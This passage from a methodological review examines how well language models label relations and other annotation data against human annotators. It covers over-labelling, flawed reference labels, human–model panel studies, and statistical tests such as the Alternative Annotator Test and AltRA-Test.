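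By the arithmetic above, GPT-4's main problem was over-labelling, or assigning relations to pairs that have none. Supplying the sentence did not prevent this. Confusion between similar labels, such as "member of" and "employee of", was a small part of the problem, although the study's discussion of errors begins with it.

MPT Instruct had a lower rate of false relations, between 46% and 65%, even though it was by far the worst labeller. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model labels well, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many real relations the model found.

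### Product types in online retail

Over-labelling also appeared in a closed-book task. In *Knowledge Graph Completion Models are Few-shot Learners*, Chen, Ma and colleagues at Walmart (2023) asked Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label pairs of product types as "complementary", "substitutable" or "irrelevant". The reference labels came from a consensus of crowd workers, a weaker standard than expert labels.

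For 1,045 pairs of electronics, the reference labels were 769 "irrelevant", 264 "complementary" and 12 "substitutable". PaLM labelled 57.5% of the pairs correctly with only a description of the task, 67.6% when the prompt also defined the relations, and 73.8% with three examples of each. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models perform well enough to replace human labelling, but answering "irrelevant" every time would have been correct for 73.6% of the pairs. PaLM's labels were still more informative than that constant answer, because it correctly identified some of the complementary or substitutable pairs. The published precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.40 for its best prompt, compared with 0 for the constant answer.

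By the same calculation, PaLM labelled about 548 pairs complementary with the bare prompt, twice as many as in the reference labels, and 335 of those were wrong. Adding definitions and examples reduced the number to about 330, half of them wrong, but lowered recall from 81% to 63%. PaLM also labelled 27 pairs substitutable, six of them correctly. On a smaller set of grocery pairs, PaLM reached 73.9% and GPT-3.5 reached 66.6%.

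Some of the disagreement is due more to the task than to the model. Two people with long experience of online shopping labelled the electronics pairs separately and agreed on only 76% of them. PaLM agreed with one person on 69% of the pairs and with the other on 74%.

### Biomedical relations

Biomedical text has better reference labels, because specialists usually annotate it under a long codebook. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on seven datasets without worked examples. The models had to find the entities as well as the relations. If a model wrote "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" where the reference label had "psychosis", the whole relation counted as wrong. The scores are therefore lower than they would be if the models only had to label entity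 pairs that were already marked. The results below cover six of the datasets and leave out the seventh, on drug combinations, which can involve more than two entities.

| Dataset | Relation types | GPT-4-turbo F1 | o1 F1 | o1 precision | o1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (side effects of drugs) | 1 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
| GDA (genes and diseases) | 1 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 57.6 |
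| CDR (chemicals that cause diseases) | 1 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 4 | 30.4 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 29.3 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 5 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| BioRED (several kinds of entity) | 8 | 9.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 18.6 |

GPT-4-turbo and o1 both did best on datasets with only one relation type. Reasoning helped on datasets with more types, and o1 more than doubled GPT-4-turbo's score on BioRED, where some abstracts contain over 90 relations. Brokman and colleagues describe the overall results as close to those of trained models, but this overstates the results on ChemProt, where a much smaller trained model had scored 69.0.

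Missing instructions explain a large part of these low scores. In *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, Zhao and Goto (2025) first gave GPT-4o a short prompt like those in earlier studies, plus three random examples, and it had a macro-F1 of 27.4 on BioRED. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each relation, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Adding all 16 pages of BioRED's codebook to the prompt made almost no difference. Zhao and Goto therefore divided the codebook by entity type and gave GPT-4o only the sections that applied to the pairs it was labeling. GPT-4o first identified the related pairs, then named each relation, and finally checked its answers against the rules for exceptions.

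They also let GPT-4o reason in ordinary prose before converting its answer to a fixed format. This change alone raised macro-F1 on BioRED to 40.6. Adding the codebook sections raised it to 56.7, close to the 58.9 of a classifier trained on the dataset. On BC5CDR, which Brokman and colleagues call CDR, the two changes together raised macro-F1 from 61.8 to 78.1, well above a trained classifier's 65.0.

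One of the errors they fixed illustrates how a model could interpret a medical finding correctly and still mislabel it by not following the codebook. A paper reports that the drug mexiletine controlled a patient's ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat. The model labelled the pair "positive correlation", presumably because the drug helped. Under BioRED's rules, a drug that treats a disease has a "negative correlation" with it.

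By June 2026, open models that fit on a single workstation could do comparable work. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* tested four models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families on BioREDirect, a version of BioRED whose test set has 400 abstracts and 6,036 relations. The prompts marked the entities and included descriptions of each relation from the codebook. The best micro-F1, which pools all relations so common types count more, was 44, compared with 34 in an earlier test of DeepSeek-V3 and 56 for a classifier trained on the data. On macro-F1, which weights every relation type equally, the best language model beat the trained classifier, 45 to 38.

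The vague label "association" accounts for much of that reversal. It covers 2,759 of the 6,036 relations, and Gemma 4 31B scored between 20 and 29 on it, depending on the set-up, while the trained classifier scored 54. On "bind", which has a clear meaning, Gemma scored 59 and the classifier 47. The classifier had seen thousands of examples and learned from them when annotators fall back on "association", which is something a written description does not convey. The four models have 25 to 35 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest commercial models of 2026 would perform.

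### Why models both over-label and miss relations

The June 2026 benchmark tested the same models in two set-ups. In one, the model received one pair of entities at a time and chose a relation or "none". In the other, it received all the entities in an abstract and was asked to list every relation among them. The models found more of the real relations when they judged pairs separately, but they also produced more false ones. Many of the false relations directly linked entities that were connected only through a third. For example, if an abstract says that a drug blocks a protein and that the protein drives a disease, a model may label the drug and the disease as directly related when the reference labels contain only the two steps. When the models made a list, they mostly included the prominent relations and left others out.

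Part of the over-labelling comes from the number of pairs the model has to judge. An abstract with 20 entities has 190 pairs. Suppose ten of them are related, and the model wrongly labels 10% of the other 180 as related. It will produce 18 false relations and at most ten real ones. A model that writes a single list doesn't judge those 180 pairs separately, but it has to keep going until the list is complete. Brokman and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's lists fell further behind the reference labels as the number of relations in an abstract grew.

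Zhao and Goto found that an earlier version of GPT-4 listed too many relations on the same chemical–disease data, with an average of 2.88 per abstract against 2.16 in the reference labels. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can hold if a model adds relations to the many abstracts that have one or two and omits some from the few that have a lot. The two studies also used different prompts, which could be enough to explain the difference.

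As a compromise between single pairs and full lists, the 2026 benchmark also gave the models overlapping groups of five entities, so that every pair appeared in at least one group, and settled conflicts by majority vote. Precision was higher than with the pair-by-pair method, and the models found some of the relations they had missed with the full list. Grouping also cost less money than judging every pair separately, which cost up to 25 times as much as asking for one list.

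Newer models can miss relations rather than over-label. On DDI, o1 had much higher precision than GPT-4-turbo (46% against 28%) but slightly lower recall (29% against 34%). In the CrossRE study by Li and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 missed most of the real relations until it had a fuller prompt. PaLM over-labelled product pairs, and adding definitions and examples reduced this. In both cases, the shorter prompt left unclear how strong a connection had to be to count as a relation, and the fuller prompt specified it. A model that labels too many relations and one that misses them can have the same F1, so a comparison should report precision and recall separately.

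### Mistakes in the reference labels

All these scores count a disagreement with the reference label as the model's error, which is sometimes unfair, as a few examples from REFinD show. One sentence calls ActiveCare "a Delaware corporation". The expert label for the company and the state is "operations in", and the models were marked wrong for answering "no/other relation" or "formed in". But a Delaware corporation is one formed under Delaware law, so "formed in" looks like the better answer. In another sentence, a man serves on the board of a university foundation. The experts chose "employee of" and the models chose "member of". REFinD's experts labelled at least three board members this way, which suggests a dataset convention that the models had no access to.

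In the biomedical datasets, Brokman and colleagues found that many relations that seemed false were real ones the annotators had missed. They suggest re-annotating the standard datasets. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* describes a case where the annotators chose a less exact label than the text supports. An abstract explicitly states that one RNA molecule binds to another, but the reference label is "association", so the model lost credit for answering "bind".

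Two studies of other labelling tasks have counted such cases. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, asked models whether a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither. The reference labels came from crowd workers. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, GPT-4o disagreed with the reference label 31 times and o3-mini 35 times. The researchers reviewed all of these sentences, 20 of which were the same for both models:

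| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the reference label | 31 | 35 |
| Annotators wrong, model right | 13 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Model wrong, annotators right | 17 | 21 |

If disagreements caused by the annotators' errors were counted as correct for the models, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 84.5% to 91% and o3-mini's from 82.5% to 87.5%. GPT-4o would gain more because it answered "no argument" more often, and many of the sentences had no clear direction when read alone.

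Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets labelled for whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 items from each and averaged the answers of four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, over four prompts. Where the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either one, then discussed any disagreements.

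| Dataset | Models disagreed with label | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

When the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong about three-fifths of the time on BEGIN but just over a quarter of the time on PAWS. The label was more likely to be wrong when the models were confident. In disagreements where their confidence was above 95%, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Nahum and colleagues also removed or reversed suspect labels in training data, which improved the classifiers they trained by up to 4%.

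### Errors that an audit of disagreements cannot find

Both audits examined only items on which the models and the reference labels differed. All other items kept their original labels, so any item that the model and the annotators got wrong in the same way still counted as correct. The error rates that Nahum and colleagues found are therefore minimum figures for their samples. The corrections could only raise the models' measured accuracy, because with two possible labels every corrected item turns a disagreement into a match. On BEGIN, this procedure would raise the combined models' accuracy from about 66% to 87%, regardless of how many errors remained among the matches.

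A small number of shared errors would cancel the gain. GPT-4o matched the reference label on 169 of the 200 minimum-wage sentences. If 13 of those matches, or about 8%, were shared errors, its true accuracy would fall back to 84.5%. For o3-mini, ten shared errors among 165 matches, or 6%, would cancel the gain. Pietroń and colleagues acknowledge the gap and do not treat the higher figures as the models' real accuracy. They suspect that shared errors are rare, because sentences on which everyone agrees are probably easier. The REFinD results give some reason to doubt this, because accuracy there fell among the items on which the models agreed most, and the models made the same mistakes as the crowd workers. An audit of disagreements is therefore least adequate for labels from crowd workers.

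Having experts check a random sample of the matches as well would fix this problem. If they checked 100 matches and found no errors, the error rate among all the matches would be unlikely to exceed about 3%, and most of GPT-4o's gain would remain. If they found eight errors, the gain would disappear.

The experts also need to judge the items without seeing the model's answer. Chen and colleagues showed their two labellers PaLM's labels and explanations and asked them to label the product pairs again. One labeller had called yogurt and fresh dips irrelevant because people in that labeller's food culture did not usually combine them. After reading that both can serve as a snack or appetiser, the labeller changed the answer to "complementary". Agreement between PaLM and this labeller on the grocery pairs rose from 55% to 82%. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but reference labels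 made this way are not an independent test of the model.

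## Panels in which people and models label the same items

In a panel study, several people and several models label the same items under the same codebook. The researchers treat none of the labels as correct, so they don't have to decide whether a model or a reference label is right when the two differ. They compare how often a model agrees with a person to how often two people agree. A model–human kappa of 0.60 is good if two people reach only 0.58 on the same items, and poor if they reach 0.85.

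A comparison between people and models is fair only if all annotators work independently, from the same instructions and on the same items. This excludes expert reviews of a model's labels, such as the one by Ríos-García and colleagues. Few panels have labelled relations, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

### Fourteen tasks from political science

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses a panel of 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Each study had sorted texts by a concept, such as negative campaigning or the treatment of climate change as a security issue. The researchers wrote a codebook from each study's published description, and the labeller decided whether the concept was present in each text.

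The labels came from 13 models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors, who are PhD students. The models were released between May 2024 and April 2026 and range from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5. Each crowd worker labelled 20 texts from a single task.

The three coders agreed well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks at an alpha of 0.4, which gave two groups of seven:

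| Tasks | Human–human alpha | Model–human alpha, all models except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the less reliable tasks, all 12 models seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Part of that lead probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the same human alphas that they then averaged, and alpha is a noisy estimate with only 100 texts. Tasks on which the coders happened to disagree more than usual fell into the lower group and lowered its human average. Across all 14 tasks, the human average is 0.45, and based on the ranges in the table, all 12 models fall between 0.38 and 0.54. Recent models therefore agreed with these coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but there is no good evidence that the models did better than the coders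 on the less reliable tasks.

The coders had no training, no practice round and no discussion of difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues left these out because a discussion would have given the coders information that the models lacked. They accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the models were compared against a lower standard. The coders were themselves authors, so they knew what the study was meant to test.

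The coders checked their labels against human labels that three of the original studies had published for the same concept, and disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other. The panel also labelled three other datasets using detailed codebooks written by other researchers. The task most like relation labelling was sorting reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.64 with the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.67, while the three coders averaged 0.46. This dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen its labels in training. On a second dataset, about nostalgia in party politics, the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other and GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with them.

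### Disagreement on the same texts

Labellers with similar alphas can still make quite different mistakes, so Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models do worse on the texts that people find hard. They set aside one coder at a time, checked whether the other two agreed, and measured how often each model matched the coder set aside. On the more reliable tasks, the 13 models matched that coder 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed and 66% when they did not. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were 81% and 65%.

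With three coders and two labels, there is always a majority. The 66% figure is how often a model sided with that majority when the coders split two to one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models also disagreed with each other more on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, which for two labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. Impurity is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that split them. An impurity of 0.25 corresponds to about two of the 13 models differing from the rest. Most models therefore usually gave the same answer even on texts that divided people, so a researcher who reviews only the items on which models disagree will miss some of the contested ones.

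*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports a related pattern for individual models on BABE, a dataset of news sentences labelled for bias. People agreed more with each other on sentences for which a model concentrated its probability on one label. The relationship was clear for two models and weak for a third.

Experts also often disagreed about the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists with relevant expertise relabelled 20 texts from each of two tasks, half chosen because the models agreed most on them and half because they agreed least. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, exactly the same percentages as the three coders. The second half contained only 20 texts across both tasks, but 60% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

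Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the codebook, and argue that a model's disagreement with a person should not automatically count as the model's error. This is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if some texts were hard to label but not ambiguous. For example, labellers may disagree about a sentence that contains three dates and two kinds of legal registration, even though only one label is right.

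### What a clearer codebook changes

If a vague codebook causes the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task, deciding whether US advisers in Cold War crises were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. They tightened the definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. The coders and models then labelled the same 100 texts again. Alpha between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

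The coders had written the new rules and had already read all 100 texts, so some of their improvement may come from a shared understanding that the written rules don't contain. The models had only the written rules to guide them, so their improvement is better evidence that the wording mattered.

Agreement also rose in an older panel after its rules became clearer. In *DepreSym* (2023), Pérez and Parapar had a psychologist, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student judge whether Reddit sentences revealed a symptom of depression in the writer. On the first three symptoms, the median kappa between two assessors was 0.38. The assessors then met to resolve ambiguities and relabelled the same sentences, and the median rose to 0.55. They could also no longer answer "undecided", so the meeting may not explain the whole gain.

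Relation codebooks leave some labelling rules unwritten. For example, board members appear to be labelled as employees in REFinD by convention. Writing this rule down would help both people and models.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest finding such gaps in two stages. Researchers first label a small random sample by hand and revise the codebook. They then run several models on more items and read those on which the models disagree, which are more likely than random items to expose a missing rule. They stop when clearer wording no longer resolves the disagreements. Before the second stage, researchers should drop models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, since those models' disagreements may only reflect poor instruction following.

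### Bounds for the texts that stay ambiguous

Some items remain open to two readings under any codebook. If the aim is to estimate how common something is, researchers can leave those items undecided and report a range. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the lower end by counting every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper end by counting every one as a yes. For N texts, let Ŷ be 1 if the label is yes and A be 1 if the text is ambiguous. The true share of yes answers then lies between

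(1/N) × Σ (1 − A)Ŷ and (1/N) × Σ [(1 − A)Ŷ + A]

Suppose a team labels 1,000 sentences for whether they report an acquisition. If 100 are ambiguous and 200 of the other 900 get a yes, then between 20% and 30% of the sentences report an acquisition. The width of this range always equals the share of ambiguous sentences.

Nobody can check a million sentences for ambiguity, so the researchers estimate A from disagreement among models and correct the estimate with a random sample that people review. For each text, the corrected value is

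Ã = Â + (S / Pr(S = 1)) × (A − Â)

Here Â is the estimate from model disagreement, S is 1 if a person reviewed the text, and Pr(S = 1) is the probability of selecting it for review. If the estimate from model disagreement is that 8% of texts are ambiguous, and the rate among the reviewed texts is three percentage points higher than the estimate for those same texts, the corrected share is 11% and the range is 11 points wide.

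This method assumes that the labels on the unambiguous texts are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. It also suits counting better than training classifiers, because a classifier that learns from single labels needs one for every item. A team building training data would therefore have to drop the ambiguous items or choose a label for them anyway.

### Car features, a task closer to relation labelling

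*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer in structure to relation labelling. The labeller sees a phrase from a car advert and about 16 features from the manufacturer's catalogue for that car, and selects any features the phrase refers to. As in relation labelling, the labeller judges whether two named things are linked and can answer that they are not, but here there is only one kind of link. The human annotators were university students, and the model was Gemini 3.6 Flash.

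| | Human–human | Human–model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same features selected | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.641 | 0.682 |
| 95% interval for kappa | 0.549 to 0.725 | 0.653 to 0.708 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with credit for partial overlap | 0.556 | 0.679 |

The table shows higher agreement between the model and people than between people, but the two columns cover different sets of phrases. Only 108 phrases had answers from at least two people, while the model relabelled a selected set of 1,301. Phrases also vary in difficulty, and the model matched the person exactly on 82% of those the person linked to nothing, 74% of those with one link, and only 14% of those with four or more. If the 108 phrases included a larger share of difficult ones, the human figure would be lower for that reason alone. Ventirozos and colleagues recognise the problem and claim only that the model is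 as reliable as one more human annotator. Measuring both kinds of agreement on the 108 shared phrases would have been a more direct comparison.

Two other choices favour the model. The team developed its prompt on the same 1,301 records, which may have raised the human–model figures somewhat. They also screened their annotators against the model, and removing people who disagree with a model always raises its agreement with those who remain. They removed two annotators whose kappas with the model were 0.03 and 0.23, and human–model kappa over the whole corpus rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The removals were justified, since a manual review found that both had misunderstood the task. One habitually linked unrelated features, such as the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

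Much of the human disagreement was about how many features to select. In 25% of the 118 pairs of answers, the selections overlapped but one person had selected more. In another 22%, the selections had nothing in common, usually because one person had selected nothing. Fatigue or haste could explain many of these omissions, and a model is less prone to either.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports similar results for a task in which labellers record how research papers describe their annotation work. The best of six models agreed with people 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.606), while two people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.585). These differences are too small to matter, and choosing the best of six models after seeing the scores tends to overstate how well that model performs.

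### Panels in which people agreed better with each other

Other panels favour people. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used long guidelines from commercial annotation work and ten professional annotators. For each of seven datasets, all ten labelled about 50 practice items and asked questions, and the team revised the guidelines. Five of them then independently labelled each of 1,500 items. The political science coders did not have this preparation.

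People scored 88.9% on average, and a model with a plain prompt scored 59.9%. The best system combined three model annotators with a model that chose between their answers. It reached 74.7% after being tuned on 200 human-labelled items per task.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between people and models. A label counts as correct if at least two of the five annotators gave it. An annotator's own label counts towards the two, so a person needs only one colleague to agree, while a model needs two people. One dataset also required labellers to find medical entities in the text, and the plain model scored 16% on it. The gap is still large without that dataset, with averages of 90% for people, 67% for the plain model and 81% for the best system.

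The kappa values, by contrast, overstate how well models agree with people. Ke and colleagues calculate a model's kappa by adding the model to the five people as a sixth labeller. Ten of the 15 pairs in that panel contain no model, so even a terrible labeller would get a respectable score. On the six datasets with kappa values, the average is 0.61 for the people alone, 0.54 with the plain model added and 0.59 with the best system added. With the human pairs removed, the average kappa between model and person is roughly 0.41 for the plain model and 0.57 for the best system. On a dataset about image attribution, the plain model's kappa falls from the published 0.42 to less than 0.1.

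The dataset most like a long relation list has 31 categories of billing scenario. People scored 94.7% on it, the plain model 79.8% and the tuned system 92.6%. Models can therefore handle long guidelines with many labels, but here they came close to the human score only after tuning on human labels. Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for text and a Qwen3 model for images, both from 2025, and newer models might need less tuning.

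*DepreSym* gives an idea of how much models have improved. In 2023, pairs of human assessors had a kappa of 0.58 to 0.65 over all 21 symptoms. GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.52 to 0.54 with each assessor, and ChatGPT only 0.29 to 0.32. Both models labelled too many sentences relevant. At least two assessors called 4,531 sentences relevant, while GPT-4 called 7,051 relevant and ChatGPT 11,635. The models' negative labels were much more reliable, and a majority of the assessors agreed with 97% of ChatGPT's. Pérez and Parapar suggest that models and people could therefore divide the work. On these figures, a model could discard the sentences it calls irrelevant and leave the rest for people to check.

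*Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of people who promote cryptocurrencies online, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Two coders applied 36 themes to 120 interview segments and agreed with an alpha of 0.78. Their alphas with a set of model-assisted labels were only 0.55 and 0.59. However, the model had been used to suggest themes before the human coding began, not to apply the finished codebook, so the comparison was not a fair one.

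### Experts, trained annotators and crowd workers as yardsticks

The expert panel in the political science study shows how much the standard "as good as a human annotator" can vary. The table gives the percentage of matching labels for different pairs of labellers.

| Pair | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Expert and PhD student | 90.0% | 55.5% |
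| Expert and model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Expert and crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Two crowd workers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

On the clearer texts, crowd workers agreed with each other 60% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. The models agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the experts far less often. The differences in the last column mean little because it covers only 20 texts. Across all 14 tasks, the crowd workers also agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

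Subject expertise does not always explain differences in agreement. In the depression study, the psychologist matched the consensus of the other two assessors 87.6% of the time, and the PhD student, a computer scientist, did so 86.9% of the time. Both had received the same briefing and guidelines. GPT-4 scored about 79% on both comparisons.

Training annotators does not guarantee a useful standard either. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues taught 24 linguistics students for a semester to label evaluative language in TED talks. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an emotion (Affect), an assessment of a person (Judgement) or an assessment of a thing (Appreciation). A senior linguist and three open models also labelled 440 of the sentences.

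| Krippendorff's alpha | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Models and senior linguist | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models did better than the students in every category, but this reflects the task more than the models' ability. For the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation and another chose Judgement. The guidelines did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. The second row is also lower than the third because it includes the agreement between the students themselves. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human labels nor the models' labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

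### The Alternative Annotator Test

Most of these studies compare two averages and judge by eye whether they are close. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace this with a formal decision. Their test needs at least three annotators and, as a rule, 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

1. Set aside one annotator. For every item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
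2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
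5. Calculate the share of annotators whom the model beats. If it is at least half, the model passes.

Suppose that three colleagues label a pair "treats", "treats" and "no relation". The model chooses "treats" and matches two of the three. The person set aside chooses "no relation" and matches one, so the model wins this item. Now suppose that the model wins 15 of 100 items, the person wins 20 and they tie on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on 80% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85%.

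The result depends on the allowance, ε. With an allowance of 0.2, the person's 85% becomes 65%, and the model's lead of 15 points is statistically significant. With an allowance of 0.1, the lead is only five points, which could easily be chance. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore pass against experts even if it matches the other experts' labels less often than an expert does. A pass means little unless the researchers also report who the annotators were and what allowance they used.

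The researchers tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. One of these datasets, WAX, involves a task close to relation labelling. Eight crowd workers labelled 246 pairs of associated words, choosing from 16 types of relation. Two workers gave the same label only 33% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.26). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each beat four of the eight workers, just enough to pass, but matched the workers' majority label on fewer than 40% of the pairs.

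GPT-4o would have failed the same test with most panels of three workers and 100 word pairs. When the researchers repeatedly drew panels of that size at random, it beat an average of only 17% of the workers.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares a model with each annotator in turn, so it works best when the same people label every item. Crowd workers often label only a few items, and many published datasets do not record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It needs at least three human labels per item, from any annotators.

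The researchers draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and pick three human labels for each. They make a copy of this set in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human set and for the mixed set, and repeat the procedure 300 times. The model passes if alpha for the mixed set, plus a small margin, is higher than alpha for the all-human set in at least 95% of the repetitions.

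With three labels per item, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed set's alpha can fall to 0.56, and if they have 0.90, it can fall only to 0.89. Replacing one label in three affects two of the three pairs of labels on each item, so a tenth more disagreement in the whole set allows about 15% more disagreement between the model and a person than between two people.

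This rule can be applied roughly to the political science results. Human alpha averaged 0.61 there, so a model would need about 0.55 with the coders to stay within the margin, even before allowing for sampling error. The models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, so some models with "comparable" agreement in that study would probably fail this test.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, under which models reason before giving a label, they passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). With each model's best prompt for the dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat generous because each model had up to five chances to pass. A majority vote over three kinds of prompt, which a team could choose in advance, passed in 83.

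The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed the check on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha was 0.90 for the humans and 0.61 for the best mixed set. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025. A team therefore cannot rely on a model's reputation or on a pass from someone else's dataset. Repeating the check takes fairly little work, because models that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

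One image dataset had trusted labels to check the pass or fail verdicts against. Human annotators were right on 94% of its items. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. The other 36 combinations were less accurate, and all of them failed.

### What a pass does not show

The margin grows with human disagreement, so a useless model can pass the test if people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, and several of their own datasets fall below that threshold.

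A model also does better on both tests by agreeing with the annotators, even when they are wrong, so neither test can detect an error that the model shares with them. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test always gives the annotators' majority label. On the Mississippi Power sentence, that label would be "formed on", the crowd workers' wrong answer.

A model can also pass the test on the full pool of annotators but fail it for some groups of them. DICES-350 records which chatbot conversations people consider unsafe, along with the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the full pool. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Relation labels depend less on personal outlook, but groups of annotators can still disagree,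 for instance if chemists and physicians interpret "treats" differently.

Both tests compare the model with a single annotator, but many datasets use the majority vote of three. If three people are each right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, their majority is right on about 90%. A model that is right on 80% is a fair substitute for any one of them but clearly worse than the vote.

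For relation data, the test's most serious weakness is that a model can pass while never using one of the labels. A single kappa for the whole list can hide the same failure. Suppose that people disagree on 10% of all comparisons between two labels, so that the margin allows about 11%. A model that never uses a relation found in 1% of the pairs adds at most 0.7 percentage points of disagreement, so it can pass on a large enough sample if it labels everything else as consistently as a person would. Testing each relation separately would expose the failure, but a random sample of 100 pairs would contain only about one example of the missing relation.

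## Comparisons between models: agreement, repetition and shared errors

Comparing two models takes far less work than comparing either with people, because nobody has to label anything by hand. A team can run ChatGPT and GPT-4 over the same sentences and count how often their labels match. But labels can match because both models are right or because both made the same mistake, and the team cannot tell which without a reference label.

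### What accuracy implies about agreement

If two models are accurate, they have to agree. Let a be the share of items that one model labels correctly and b the share for the other. Their errors together cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the items. On all the rest both models are right, so they give the same label:

agreement ≥ a + b − 1

Two models that are each right on 90% of items must agree on at least 80% of them. But two models can agree on every item and be wrong on every one, so high agreement does not show that either model is accurate.

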